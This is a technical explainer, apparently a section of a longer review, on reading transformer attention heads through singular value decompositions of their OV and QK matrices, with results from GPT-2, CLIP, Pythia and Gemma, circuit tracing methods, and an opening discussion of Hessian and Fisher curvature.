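In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI company Conjecture, proposed that the strongest pairs of read and write directions in this matrix are the head's meaningful parts. They reasoned that because the residual stream carries information linearly, a matrix has its largest effect on the directions it stretches most. An SVD finds these directions without any text, training or sparsity setting.

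### From a head's weights to pairs of directions

Let $x_j$ be the normalised activation at position $j$. The head first computes a value, $W_Vx_j$, which has only $k$ entries. It averages the values using the attention weights $A_{ij}$, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps the average back to the $d$ dimensions of the stream. Position $i$ therefore receives

$$W_O\sum_jA_{ij}\,W_Vx_j=\sum_jA_{ij}\,(W_OW_V)\,x_j.$$

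The attention weights are plain numbers, so $W_O$ can move inside the sum, where it meets $W_V$ and forms the OV matrix. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768 and $k$ is 64. The OV matrix has 589,824 entries, but everything it transmits passes through 64 numbers, so its rank is at most 64. Its SVD is

$$W_OW_V=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\sigma_r\,u_rv_r^\top.$$

When the head attends to a position with weight $a$, term $r$ reads the activation $x$ there along $v_r$ and adds $a\,\sigma_r\,(v_r\cdot x)\,u_r$ to the residual stream. (Papers that write activations as rows swap $u$ and $v$.) At least 704 of the 768 singular values are zero, so the head adds nothing when $x$ lies in the span of the corresponding $v_r$. Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, suggests that this lets the model skip unnecessary updates.

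Applying the SVD to the product $W_OW_V$, rather than to $W_V$ or $W_O$ separately, gives singular vectors that don't depend on how the product is factored. For any invertible $k\times k$ matrix $R$, replacing $W_V$ with $RW_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_OR^{-1}$ leaves the product and the head's behaviour unchanged, but generally changes the singular vectors of the separate matrices.

GPT-2's heads also add biases. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) handles them as in bilinear layers, by appending a 1 to every activation and adding the column $W_Ob_V+b_O/H$ to the OV matrix, where $b_V$ and $b_O$ are the biases and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer. Attention weights sum to one, so the appended entry is still 1 after averaging. The extra column raises the rank to 65.

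### Turning a direction into words

A write direction is a list of 768 numbers. To read it, one can borrow the model's own last step. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ has a row for each of about 50,000 tokens, and the model multiplies it by the final activation to get a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The same matrix can score a singular vector:

1. Take the write direction $u_r$.
2. Compute $W_Uu_r$, the dot product of $u_r$ with every token's row.
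3. Sort the tokens by score and keep the top ten or twenty.
4. Look for something they have in common.

Ignoring the final normalisation, the list shows which tokens would become more likely if the head wrote along $u_r$ and no later layer responded to it. This is a fair approximation near the end of the model, but in GPT-2 small, 11 later layers can use or alter what a first-layer head writes. Comparing $v_r$ with the tokens' input embeddings gives a similar list for the direction the head reads, but after the first layer the residual stream contains much more than the current token's embedding.

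The SVD also doesn't fix the signs of the singular vectors, since $u_rv_r^\top=(-u_r)(-v_r)^\top$. Suppose $\sigma_r$ is 3, and $u_r$ gives "fire" a score of 0.5 and "ice" a score of −0.5. With full attention, an activation with $v_r\cdot x=2$ raises the logit for "fire" by 3 and lowers the logit for "ice" by 3. An activation with $v_r\cdot x=-2$ does the reverse. The weights allow both effects, so we need the model's activations to see which of them it uses.

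Millidge and Black looked at both ends of each list and found a direction much like this one, with fire at one end and ice at the other. Molina kept only the sign that brings the write direction closest to some token's embedding. This halves the amount to read, but it could discard the half that the model uses more.

### What the lists look like in GPT-2

Millidge and Black mostly studied GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 heads each. In one head near the end of the model, nearly every list concerned written culture. Different directions covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, especially Twitter. A second head had directions for playing, performers and organisations. The first direction in a head usually produced only the most common words, and some heads had few readable lists.

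They estimated that 70 to 80% of the top 50 directions were highly interpretable in the later layers, but they published counts only for MLP matrices. For attention heads, the evidence consists of examples and the researchers' impressions. Labelling 50 directions in each head would have meant 19,200 lists and about 100 hours of work. For the MLP matrices, they labelled 960 directions by hand in about six hours, accepting a list if roughly 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one theme. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. The share it accepted often rose from 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones, though they warn that GPT-3 tended to invent themes. Lists became less readable as singular values shrank in one count but not in the other.

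(*SVD* methods for MLP layers have continued separately. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, from 2026, proposes one as a training-free alternative to sparse autoencoders and transcoders.)

Molina examined the left and right singular vectors of the OV matrices in three layers of GPT-2 small. None of the 12 heads in the first layer showed an interpretable pattern, compared with one in the sixth layer and nine in the last. The head in the sixth layer had terms from politics and chemistry. In the last layer, one head related jobs and industries, with read and write pairs such as "Dairy" and "USDA", or "trading" and "Sales". Others handled place names, gendered words or punctuation, and one wrote roughly what it read.

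The blank result for the first layer is hard to interpret. The unembedding matrix may be the wrong way to translate vectors into tokens so early in the model. A head may also do something simple that the SVD can't reveal. If a head copies everything in some 64-dimensional space, multiplying it all by the same number, then all 64 singular values are equal and the singular vectors are arbitrary, like those of the regular pentagon.

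Another of Molina's experiments is weak evidence that this happens. Molina multiplied the embeddings of common nouns by each head's whole OV matrix, and most first-layer heads returned the same word, such as "time" for "time". However, Molina added the original embedding back before looking up the nearest token, so a head that contributed very little would have given the same result.

### Are singular vectors better than other directions?

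People are good at finding themes in lists of words, so these readings need a comparison. Millidge and Black applied their procedure to random matrices and found no themes. This makes it unlikely that they imagined most of the patterns, although they judged the random lists by eye too.

The 2022 results don't show that the singular vectors are the right way to divide up a head. All 64 write directions of a head about written culture lie in the same small subspace, and a random mixture of them might also produce words about books and newspapers. A stricter control, which those results don't include, would compare the singular vectors with such mixtures, ideally with labellers who don't know which is which.

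A reader of that work raised the related problem that when two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can thoroughly mix their singular vectors. Millidge and Black's side replied that the values in their example were reasonably well spaced, falling roughly exponentially to about 0.6 at the 64th. That answers the objection for that head, but doesn't show whether the singular values of heads that copy are also well spaced.

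Ranking the directions by size is also questionable. Davis Brown, who had applied the SVD to image networks, commented that the top direction was systematically less interpretable there too. In one network it tended to respond to fur or hair, which many classes share. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the weight matrices of BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of a matrix of independent random numbers. Some types of matrix stayed close to the law. Others departed from it among both the largest and the smallest singular values, where the singular vectors also overlapped considerably with the main directions of the activations. Training apparently leaves information in the directions with the smallest singular values, which a list of the top 20 or 50 would miss.

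### Labelling CLIP's heads without images

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that map their inputs into a shared space, so directions in the image network can be labeled with phrases. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) labels the singular vectors in the last four layers of a CLIP model this way. Each layer has 16 heads and each head has 64 singular vectors, for 4,096 vectors in all.

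They multiply each write direction by CLIP's final projection matrix, which takes it into the shared space. They then approximate it as a sum of a few phrases from a large dictionary, with positive coefficients. Taking the phrases nearest to the vector would give near-synonyms and miss part of its content, so the algorithm builds the sum one phrase at a time. At each step it picks the phrase $\gamma$ with the highest value of

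$$\rho\cdot\gamma+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}s\cdot\gamma,$$

where $\rho$ is the part of the vector still unexplained and $S$ is the set of phrases chosen so far. The first term favours phrases that explain what is left, and the second favours phrases similar to those already in the set. After each choice, the algorithm refits all the coefficients.

With $\lambda=0.3$ and five phrases per vector, the phrases for one vector were "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and two more about red. Those for another included "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". A third vector's phrases were about pairs, including "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos".

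A language model rated these sets as more coherent than sets chosen only for accuracy. This is partly expected, because the algorithm selects for similarity between phrases. Two other checks are more convincing. Replacing the singular vectors in the last layer with their approximations barely changed CLIP's accuracy on several classification tasks. Gentile and colleagues also searched a collection of about 12 million images for those that best matched each vector, and a vision model generally rated them as fitting the phrases.

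Their fine-tuning experiment comes close to a test with a known answer. They trained CLIP further on flowers, pets or birds, then decomposed the change in each OV matrix. A language model classified most of the resulting singular vectors' labels as belonging to the right domain, such as "alpine flowers" or "english bulldog".

Producing the labels requires no images and no fitting to activations, but the labels depend on CLIP's text encoder and on which phrases the dictionary contains. The last layers of CLIP are also a favourable setting for this method, because they write almost directly into the space CLIP uses for both images and text.

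### Finding the directions a task uses

The SVD lists what a head can write, but not what it writes on a particular task. Ahmad and colleagues add data to answer that. They decompose every QK, OV and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, keep the singular vectors fixed, and learn a mask $m_r$ between 0 and 1 for each. For the OV and MLP matrices, the masked version computes

$$\sum_r\sigma_r\,u_r\,v_r^\top\big(m_rx+(1-m_r)\,x'\big),$$

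where $x'$ is the activation from a similar prompt with a different correct answer. Training keeps the output close to the original model's and penalises the sum of the masks. The masks resemble SPD's causal importances, except that there is one set per task instead of one per input, and training can't adjust the parts themselves.

The experiments used three tasks from earlier research. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In another, it chooses "he" or "she" to match a name. In the third, it completes a year that should be later than one mentioned earlier. In the table, a direction counts as kept if its mask is above 0.01. Exact match is apparently the share of prompts on which the masked model gives the same answer as the original.

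| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, masked | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 8.7% | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Pronoun | 3.2% | 77% | 75% | 86% |
| Year | 4.8% | – | – | 33% |

These percentages make the tasks look simpler than they are. Outside the QK matrices, a direction with a mask of zero takes its value from the other prompt instead of being removed. The two prompts have nearly the same wording, so that direction can still supply grammar and context. The masks therefore identify directions that carry the *difference* between the prompts, which is a weaker requirement than VPD's ablations impose. Ahmad and colleagues write that their directions do much better than the largest or randomly chosen ones, but they don't report the figures.

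On the pronoun task, they also measured how far activations point along the read directions of several heads. The results show that labels read from weights alone don't reveal whether a direction helps the model choose a pronoun. One direction in the last layer has a singular value of 22.07 and top tokens such as "herself" and "her". Its average reading was 0.755 on prompts that call for "he" and 0.774 on prompts that call for "she", so it pushes toward feminine words either way, and its mask was almost zero. A direction in the previous layer has a singular value of only 9.15 and similar, equally clear top tokens. Its reading was −0.273 for "he" and 0.652 for "she", so of the two, only this direction helps the model choose.

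### Whether edits do what the labels predict

If a direction's label is right, removing or strengthening the direction should have a predictable effect. Millidge and Black subtracted $\sigma_ru_rv_r^\top$ for the fire direction from a late head in GPT-2 medium. On a prompt that strongly suggested "fire", the probability of "fire" fell much more than when they removed other directions, and it rose when they removed the ice direction. But they found that these edits rarely change the model's overall behaviour, because many layers do similar work. In reply to a reader, they said they hadn't tried removing every uninterpretable direction, or every interpretable one, and suspected that either would do too much damage to be informative.

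Gentile and colleagues ran larger tests and included random edits. For the Waterbirds dataset, where misleading backgrounds make birds harder to classify, they removed the directions whose labels concerned backgrounds. For three other datasets, they scaled each singular value according to how well its label matched the class names.

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Random edit | Edit based on labels |
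|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, overall | 73.5 | 72.0 | 82.7 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 47.9 | 45.1 | 70.6 |
| Flowers | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Textures | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

The Waterbirds result is the best evidence so far that these labels predict behaviour. The older approach of removing whole heads reached 68.0% accuracy on the worst group, so most of the gain doesn't require dividing heads into singular vectors. The gains on the other datasets are small.

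An edit meant to suppress violent and sexual content had little effect. It was supposed to make CLIP retrieve safe items even when the query was unsafe. The share of unsafe text queries with the right safe image among the top ten results rose from 29.3% to 29.5%, and the equivalent share for unsafe image queries rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. A model trained for this purpose scored 46.3% and 62.3%. The relevant information may lie in other layers or in the MLPs, which the edit didn't change.

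Ahmad and colleagues tested their pronoun directions by replacing each reading with its average for the opposite gender. For the direction with readings of −0.273 and 0.652, this moves the stream by about $0.925\times9.15\approx8.5$ units along $u_r$. They also tried scaling these changes. The table shows how many of the model's original "he" or "she" answers switched to the other pronoun.

| Size of the change | "he" to "she" | "she" to "he" |
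|---|---|---|
| Natural | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubled | 100% | 67.0% |
| Five times | 100% | 100% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe this as flipping the predictions with perfect accuracy, but it requires amplifying the change. The amplified results are also weak evidence of what the direction does in normal use. The researchers add the change to the final activation, just before the unembedding matrix, and they already know from the token lists that $W_Uu_r$ gives high scores to pronouns of one gender. A large enough step along $u_r$ will therefore favour those pronouns regardless of the direction's normal role.

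The changes of natural size are the better test, and they suggest that the chosen directions carry most of the information that decides between the pronouns when the model predicts "he". When it predicts "she", swapping the same directions lowers the average lead of "she" over "he" from 2.84 to 1.01 logits but seldom reverses it, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

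## Singular vectors of the query-key matrix: what makes a head attend

The QK matrix determines which positions a head copies from, while the OV matrix sets what it copies. As with the OV matrix, an SVD of the QK matrix gives pairs of directions, but the head reads along both directions in a pair and writes along neither.

### A score as a sum of matches

The attention score introduced earlier is the dot product of a query, $W_Qx_i$, from the attending position $i$ and a key, $W_Kx_j$, from a position $j$ no later than $i$:

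$$s_{ij}=(W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)=x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j.$$

This is a bilinear form, meaning that it is linear in each activation when the other stays fixed. In GPT-2 small, queries and keys have 64 entries, so the QK matrix has rank at most 64. Replacing it with its SVD gives

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(u_k\cdot x_i)(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

A term is large only when the activation at the attending position points along $u_k$ and the activation at the attended position points along $v_k$. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same dependence in VPD. One query subcomponent responded strongly to linking verbs such as "be" but had no causal importance on some of them, because it also needs a matching key subcomponent.

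Take the earlier matrix $W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}$ as a QK matrix, with $x_i=(1,2)$ and $x_j=(2,1)$. The score is 32, and the two terms are

$$6.71\times2.21\times2.12\approx31.5,\qquad 2.24\times0.32\times0.71\approx0.5.$$

The first term accounts for 98% of the score. But for $x_i=(3,-1)$ and $x_j=(1,-1)$, the first term is zero and the whole score of 10 comes from the second. The activations and the singular values together determine which term dominates.

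The head then divides its scores by 8, the square root of 64, and applies softmax. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides each result by their total, so the attention weights from position $i$ sum to one. GPT-2's queries and keys also have biases. Appending a 1 to every activation absorbs them, as before, and the rank stays at 64.

### A few directions at a time

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, proposed that a head's score usually comes from only a few of the 64 terms. Under their sparse decomposition hypothesis, if a head detects something in a low-dimensional subspace at each of the two positions, a distinct subset of the terms should be large when the activations have large components in those subspaces. The hypothesis doesn't require the QK matrix to be close to low-rank, and the large terms needn't have the largest singular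 values.

Franco and Crovella decide which terms count by setting aside the largest group of terms that sums to zero or less. Suppose the terms are 9, 5, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2. The last four sum to −1, and adding the 5 would make the sum positive, so 9 and 5 remain. They sum to 14, close to the true score of 13.

They applied this rule to GPT-2 small whenever a head put more than half its attention weight on one token, which they call "firing". The rule usually left 20 terms or fewer, and often only two or three. The counts were also low on 256 unrelated text snippets.

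Twenty terms out of 64 isn't strong evidence of sparsity. The rule discards many positive terms to offset the negative ones, so even if the 64 terms were independent and normally distributed, with a total two standard deviations above zero, it would leave only about ten. Two or three terms is clearly fewer than that.

Heads use the same terms on different prompts. Franco and Crovella ran 256 prompts from the indirect object identification task, like the earlier sentence about Mary and John. Head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6, counting from zero) consistently used about six terms. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one. When these heads weren't firing, a small set of terms still accounted for their scores, but it was a completely different set.

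This consistency matters because sparsity on a single prompt is easy to achieve. For any pair of activations with a nonzero score, some way of splitting the QK matrix puts the whole score into one term. Franco and Crovella compared the singular vectors with the undivided activations, but not with other splits of the same 64 dimensions, such as ones based on how the activations vary.

### Why singular vectors might match what a head responds to

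Franco and Crovella suggest an explanation that starts from a simple lemma. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Among all rank-one matrices $D$ with a Frobenius norm of 1, the one that maximises $x^\top Dy$ is

$$D=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\frac{y^\top}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

This is because $D$ can be written as $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one, so $x^\top Dy=(x\cdot u)(v\cdot y)$. The first factor is at most the length of $x$ and the second is at most the length of $y$. Both reach their maximum when $u$ points along $x$ and $v$ points along $y$.

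To make a head attend more strongly from $x$ to $y$, we can add a positive multiple of $xy^\top$ to the QK matrix, which raises the score more than any other rank-one change of the same size. This matrix is also the gradient of the score with respect to the QK matrix, so training might build singular vectors that line up with the activations the head has to match.

They line up exactly only if the different $x$ vectors are at right angles to one another, and the $y$ vectors are too. Suppose a head has to match $(1,0)$ with $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ with $(0.6,0.8)$, and its QK matrix is the sum of the two outer products:

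$$\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, with directions $(2,1)/\sqrt5$ and $(1,-2)/\sqrt5$. Each matching pair scores 1.36, of which the first term contributes 1.28, so the score is sparse. The first term is also 1.28 when the head compares $(1,0)$ with $(0.6,0.8)$, a mismatched pair that scores 1.20. The difference between the two scores comes entirely from the small second term. The largest term in a score may therefore be a poor guide to what the head distinguishes.

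Franco and Crovella expect activations that matter for the same task to be nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular. Each activation would then be a combination of a few singular vectors, which would let a head respond to more than 64 kinds of match.

Some heads don't fit the hypothesis. Head 3.0 attends to earlier copies of the current token, so it has to compare two tokens along many directions. If it gave every direction the same weight $c$, two identical activations $x$ would score $c\sum_k(u_k\cdot x)^2$. None of the 64 terms could be negative, and most would contribute. Franco and Crovella found that this head uses a broad set of terms, so the SVD doesn't give a short description of its rule, even though the rule is easy to put into words.

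### Tracing attention back to earlier heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) had already intervened on GPT-2 small to identify the heads that are important for the indirect object task. Name-mover heads attend from the last position to the correct name and copy it. S-inhibition heads, which include head 8.6, steer that attention away from the repeated name.

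Franco and Crovella tried to recover these connections from a single run on each prompt. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Start at a name-mover head that is firing.
2. Find the few terms that carry its score.
3. For every earlier head, take the output $o_i$ that it added at the attending position, and compute its contribution, $\sum_k\sqrt{\sigma_k}\,(u_k\cdot o_i)$, over those terms. Do the same at the attended position with $v_k$.
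4. At each position, keep the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies 70% of the total contribution.
5. Repeat the process from any of these heads that is also firing.

The square root divides each singular value equally between the two positions. They choose the sign of each $u_k$ that makes $u_k\cdot x_i$ positive.

Most earlier heads write at least a little into the dimensions that a later head reads, so when Franco and Crovella skipped step 2 and used all 64 terms, many heads appeared to contribute and the known connections didn't stand out. When they used only the selected terms, head 8.6 stood out as a contributor to the name movers 9.9 and 10.0, in line with the earlier study.

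Across the 256 prompts, the connections that appeared more than 170 times involved 21 heads. Eleven of them were among the 16 heads from the earlier study that these traces could have reached, which gives a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. The 16 apparently include the three name movers where the traces start, which would inflate the agreement somewhat. But the earlier study may have missed some heads. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the prompt's verb and passes signals to heads 4.11 and 8.6, and removing its signals affected the model's performance.

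Some signals have a recognisable meaning. Franco and Crovella took the 12 directions that head 9.9 used most often at the attended position and measured how far each token's activation extended into the space those directions span. The measurement cleanly separated names from other tokens.

They also tested the connections by intervening. They either removed or doubled the part of an earlier head's output that lies along the selected directions, then measured how much higher the correct name's logit was than the other name's. With some exceptions, removing this part reduced the difference and doubling it increased the difference. The edits barely changed the activations. The cosine similarity between the activations before and after was generally above 0.999, and their length typically changed by less than 1%.

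As a control, they made the same edits along randomly chosen singular vectors outside the selected set. This control is easy to beat because the selection rule had already excluded those directions as adding nothing to the score overall.

Head 9.6, another name mover, was an exception. When Franco and Crovella removed signals from only this head's input, its attention scores fell as expected, but the model did better on the task. When they removed the same signals at their source, so that other later heads lost them too, the model did worse. The singular vectors correctly identified what makes head 9.6 attend, but they don't show whether its attention helps the model answer.

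The method also leaves out MLP layers and considers only heads that are firing. It ignores strongly negative terms, which Franco and Crovella say are important for keeping a head from firing.

### From scores to attention weights

A large term has no effect on where a head attends if it raises every score equally, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a head can attend to two positions. One term adds 10 to both scaled scores, and another adds 3 to the first score only. The first position then has a score of 13 and an attention weight of 0.95. Removing the larger term lowers that score by 77% but leaves the weight at 0.95, while removing the smaller term reduces the weight to 0.5.

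Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, accounted for this competition. They looked for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head wouldn't have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace. To keep the problem manageable, they replaced the softmax with a simpler measure that compares a token with the average of the others.

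Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, returned to the actual attention weight. Their method, ACC++, splits the output of every earlier component along each singular vector, and each piece is a candidate signal. The components now include MLP layers and the token embedding. If signal $c$ adds $C_{cj}$ to the score of position $j$, its importance for attention to position $s$ is

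$$\int_0^1p_s(t)\Big(C_{cs}-\sum_jC_{cj}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt,$$

where $p(t)$ stands for the attention weights when all the scores are multiplied by $t$. The bracket compares the signal's effect on position $s$ with its average effect on all positions. A signal that raises every score equally therefore has an importance of zero.

ACC++ removes signals in order of importance until the attention weight falls below a threshold. For the indirect object task, the threshold was 2.5 times the weight each position would get if the head attended equally to all of them. The removed signals are a small set that is enough to explain the attention, though not necessarily the smallest. Most of them use only one singular vector.

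### One task, several circuits

Franco and colleagues repeated this procedure from head to head to trace a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly. They used three models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and 3,000 prompts for the indirect object task. The prompts came in 15 wordings, and the correct name could be the first or second of the two names in the opening clause.

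To compare two circuits, they listed each one's connections along with the singular vectors they used, and computed the Jaccard distance between the lists:

$$1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two circuits with 100 entries each, 60 of them shared, would have a distance of $1-60/140\approx0.57$.

GPT-2's circuits fell into two clear groups according to the order of the names. Pythia's circuits grouped mainly by wording, although the model is similar to GPT-2 in size and design. Gemma's circuits didn't follow either pattern consistently. These results are evidence against the common practice of averaging over prompts to find a single circuit for a task. For GPT-2, the average would blend two mechanisms and might not describe either.

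Head 9.9 shows how this can happen even when the same heads take part. It is a name mover in both of GPT-2's groups but receives different signals in each. The cosine similarity between the signals in the two groups' typical circuits was negative at the attending position and near zero at the attended position.

Franco and colleagues used a language model to label the signals. When the correct name came second, the labels described a feature that marks the second item in a parallel pair. Four heads wrote this feature at the correct name, and head 8.6 wrote a matching one at the final word, "to". This feature can't mark the correct name when it comes first, and the labels then described more general cues about repeated or parallel structure.

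The labels are weaker evidence than the groups. In the main labelling experiment, one language model wrote a label from 40 snippets of text where a signal was strong, and another judged whether the label fitted 20 of them better than 20 random snippets. Between 31% and 63% of signals passed, depending on the model, and passing required only a statistically reliable difference. The labels for head 9.9 came from a different model, Gemini 3 Flash, and were not part of this test. Franco and colleagues call their interpretations "suggestive but not conclusive".

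How different the circuits look also depends on the level of detail. The groups were clearest when the comparison included singular vectors, and less clear with only connections or only components. The circuits for different prompts may therefore have more in common than the phrase "different circuits" suggests. Franco and colleagues represent each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others, and they don't argue that every prompt needs its own explanation.

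They found a similar mix of shared and specific parts in mGPT, a multilingual model, using prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Mostly the same heads and MLP layers took part in every language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, so the shared components carried some language-specific signals. Circuits also differed more between languages with less similar syntax ($r=0.83$), although this correlation is based on only six language pairs.

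In all these experiments, the traces can show that an MLP layer wrote a signal, but not what caused it to do so.

### Finding channels from the weights alone

Tracing requires running the model on a prompt. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, showed that the weights alone can predict some connections. An earlier head can influence a later head's attention if it writes along a direction that the later head's QK matrix reads. Let $a_r$ be a write direction of the earlier head's OV matrix, with singular value $\tau_r$. At the attended position, the strength of the link to term $k$ of the QK matrix is

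$$\sigma_k\,\tau_r\,(v_k\cdot a_r).$$

An established measure of how strongly two heads connect, the composition score, uses the whole matrices instead:

$$\frac{\lVert M_{QK}M_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert M_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert M_{OV}\rVert}.$$

The score can hide a narrow channel. Suppose both matrices have rank 64 and equal singular values, in a stream with 768 dimensions. The score is about 0.036 if their directions are random, and only about 0.039 if one write direction matches one read direction exactly and the rest stay random. Comparing individual singular vectors would make the match obvious.

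Merullo and colleagues found that language models write features into low-rank subspaces of the residual stream, from which later layers read them. They could predict known interactions between attention heads one or more layers apart by applying the SVD to the heads. These subspaces have limited capacity, and the model had trouble copying the right item from its context when many items shared the same subspace.

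Franco and Crovella point out that Merullo and colleagues chose one or two singular vectors by hand in each case, and that most of those analyses used composition scores, which are the same for every prompt. Franco and Crovella found in their own experiments that the relevant singular vectors depended on the input. The weights can therefore show that a channel exists, but activations are needed to show whether the model uses it on a particular prompt.

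Researchers have also applied the SVD to query-key interactions in vision transformers, where the positions are patches of an image. According to Franco and colleagues, *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (Pan, Philip and colleagues, 2024) treats each left singular vector and its matching right singular vector as a pair of interacting directions. The pair increases attention between patches with similar content if the two directions are nearly the same, and can connect patches with different content if they differ.

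### Rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 adds information about position to the residual stream, so the QK matrix can read it like any other content. Pythia, Gemma 2 and many other models use rotary position embeddings instead. These rotate each query and key by angles proportional to its position before the model takes the dot product. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the score is

$$(R_iW_Qx_i)\cdot(R_jW_Kx_j)=x_i^\top W_Q^\top R_i^\top R_jW_K\,x_j=x_i^\top\big(W_Q^\top R_{j-i}W_K\big)x_j.$$

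The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the positions. The head therefore has a different QK matrix for every distance, and generally different singular vectors too.

For example, suppose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the 2 by 2 identity matrix, and each position adds a 90-degree rotation. The activation $(1,0)$ scores 1 with itself, 0 with a copy one position earlier and −1 with a copy two positions earlier.

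The 2025 method dealt with this by using position-specific QK matrices. ACC++ needs only one SVD per head because it moves the rotations from the matrix to the activations:

$$s_{ij}=(T_ix_i)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,(S_jx_j),\qquad T_i=W_Q^+R_iW_Q,\quad S_j=W_K^+R_jW_K.$$

Here $W_Q^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $W_Q$, which satisfies $W_QW_Q^+=I$ as long as $W_Q$ has full rank. So $W_QT_i=R_iW_Q$, and likewise for the keys, which leaves the score exactly the same. Franco and colleagues checked that the weight matrices in GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma were far enough from losing rank for this to work numerically.

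The singular vectors now stay fixed, but the direction that $u_k$ reads from the original activation at position $i$ is $T_i^\top u_k$, which changes with $i$. In the example with 90-degree rotations, we can take the coordinate axes as the singular vectors. When the activation $(1,0)$ attends to itself, the whole score then comes from the first term at position 0 and from the second term at position 1.

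Moving both tokens by the same amount therefore never changes the score, but it can change which singular vectors seem responsible. This could be one reason Pythia's circuits grouped by wording, since different wordings often put the names at different positions.

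## Curvature of the loss: Hessian and Fisher methods

Curvature methods rank directions by how sharply the loss rises along them, and treat those where it barely rises as candidates for removal. Singular values instead measure how much a matrix stretches each direction, and a matrix can strongly stretch a direction that doesn't affect the model's answer.

### Stiff and flat directions

At the end of training, the effect of a small step $\Delta$ on the loss depends mainly on the Hessian $H$. Written with its eigenvectors $q_i$ and eigenvalues $h_i$, the change is about

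$$\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta=\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\,(q_i\cdot\Delta)^2.$$

Each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector.

Take a network with two weights, $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, that fits its data perfectly under the loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$. Its Hessian is the average of $xx^\top$. If nine inputs in ten are $(1,1)$ and the tenth is $(1,-1)$, then

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},$$

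with eigenvalue 1.8 along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and 0.2 along $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. A step of length 0.5 raises the loss by 0.225 in the first direction and by 0.025 in the second. The first step changes $w_1+w_2$, which is the output for nine inputs in ten. The second changes $w_1-w_2$, which only the rare input depends on.

Studies cited in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) report that trained networks typically have a few stiff directions, in which the loss curves sharply, and a large bulk of eigenvalues near zero. Finding these directions is hard because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights. That is a trillion entries for a single 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix and about $5\times10^{19}$ for a model with 7 billion weights.

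### The Fisher matrix

Curvature depends on which loss one measures. The training loss compares the model's output with labels, and a real model is rarely at an exact minimum of it. One can instead measure how far the output distribution moves from where it was. The gradient of this divergence is zero at the trained weights (the problem that L3D solves with a reference output), so the second derivative is the first useful term:

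$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,p_{\theta+\delta}(y|x)\big)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta,$$

$$F(x)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(y|x)}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y|x)^\top\Big].$$

$F(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix for the input $x$. Its average over inputs is the Hessian, at the trained weights, of the divergence between the trained model's output and its output after the weights are changed. This average equals the Hessian of the training loss only under further conditions, for example if the true labels occur with the probabilities the model predicts.

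The outputs $y$ in the formula come from the model, so computing $F$ requires no labels. The curvature $F$ gives is never negative, because $\delta^\top F\delta$ is an average of squares, and it is small where the model is confident. For example, if a single weight equals the log-odds of a yes-or-no answer, the Fisher matrix is the number $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to "yes". This number is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%.

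### Flat directions as clutter

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that flat directions are a central reason that networks are hard to interpret. Many settings of the weights implement the same function, and training arrives at one of them partly by chance. One known example is that an attention head's OV matrix can be factored in many ways. Bushnaq and colleagues expect trained networks to have many more such freedoms, and they propose looking for a description of the network that stays the same under all of them. They expect this description to have fewer interactions between its parts.

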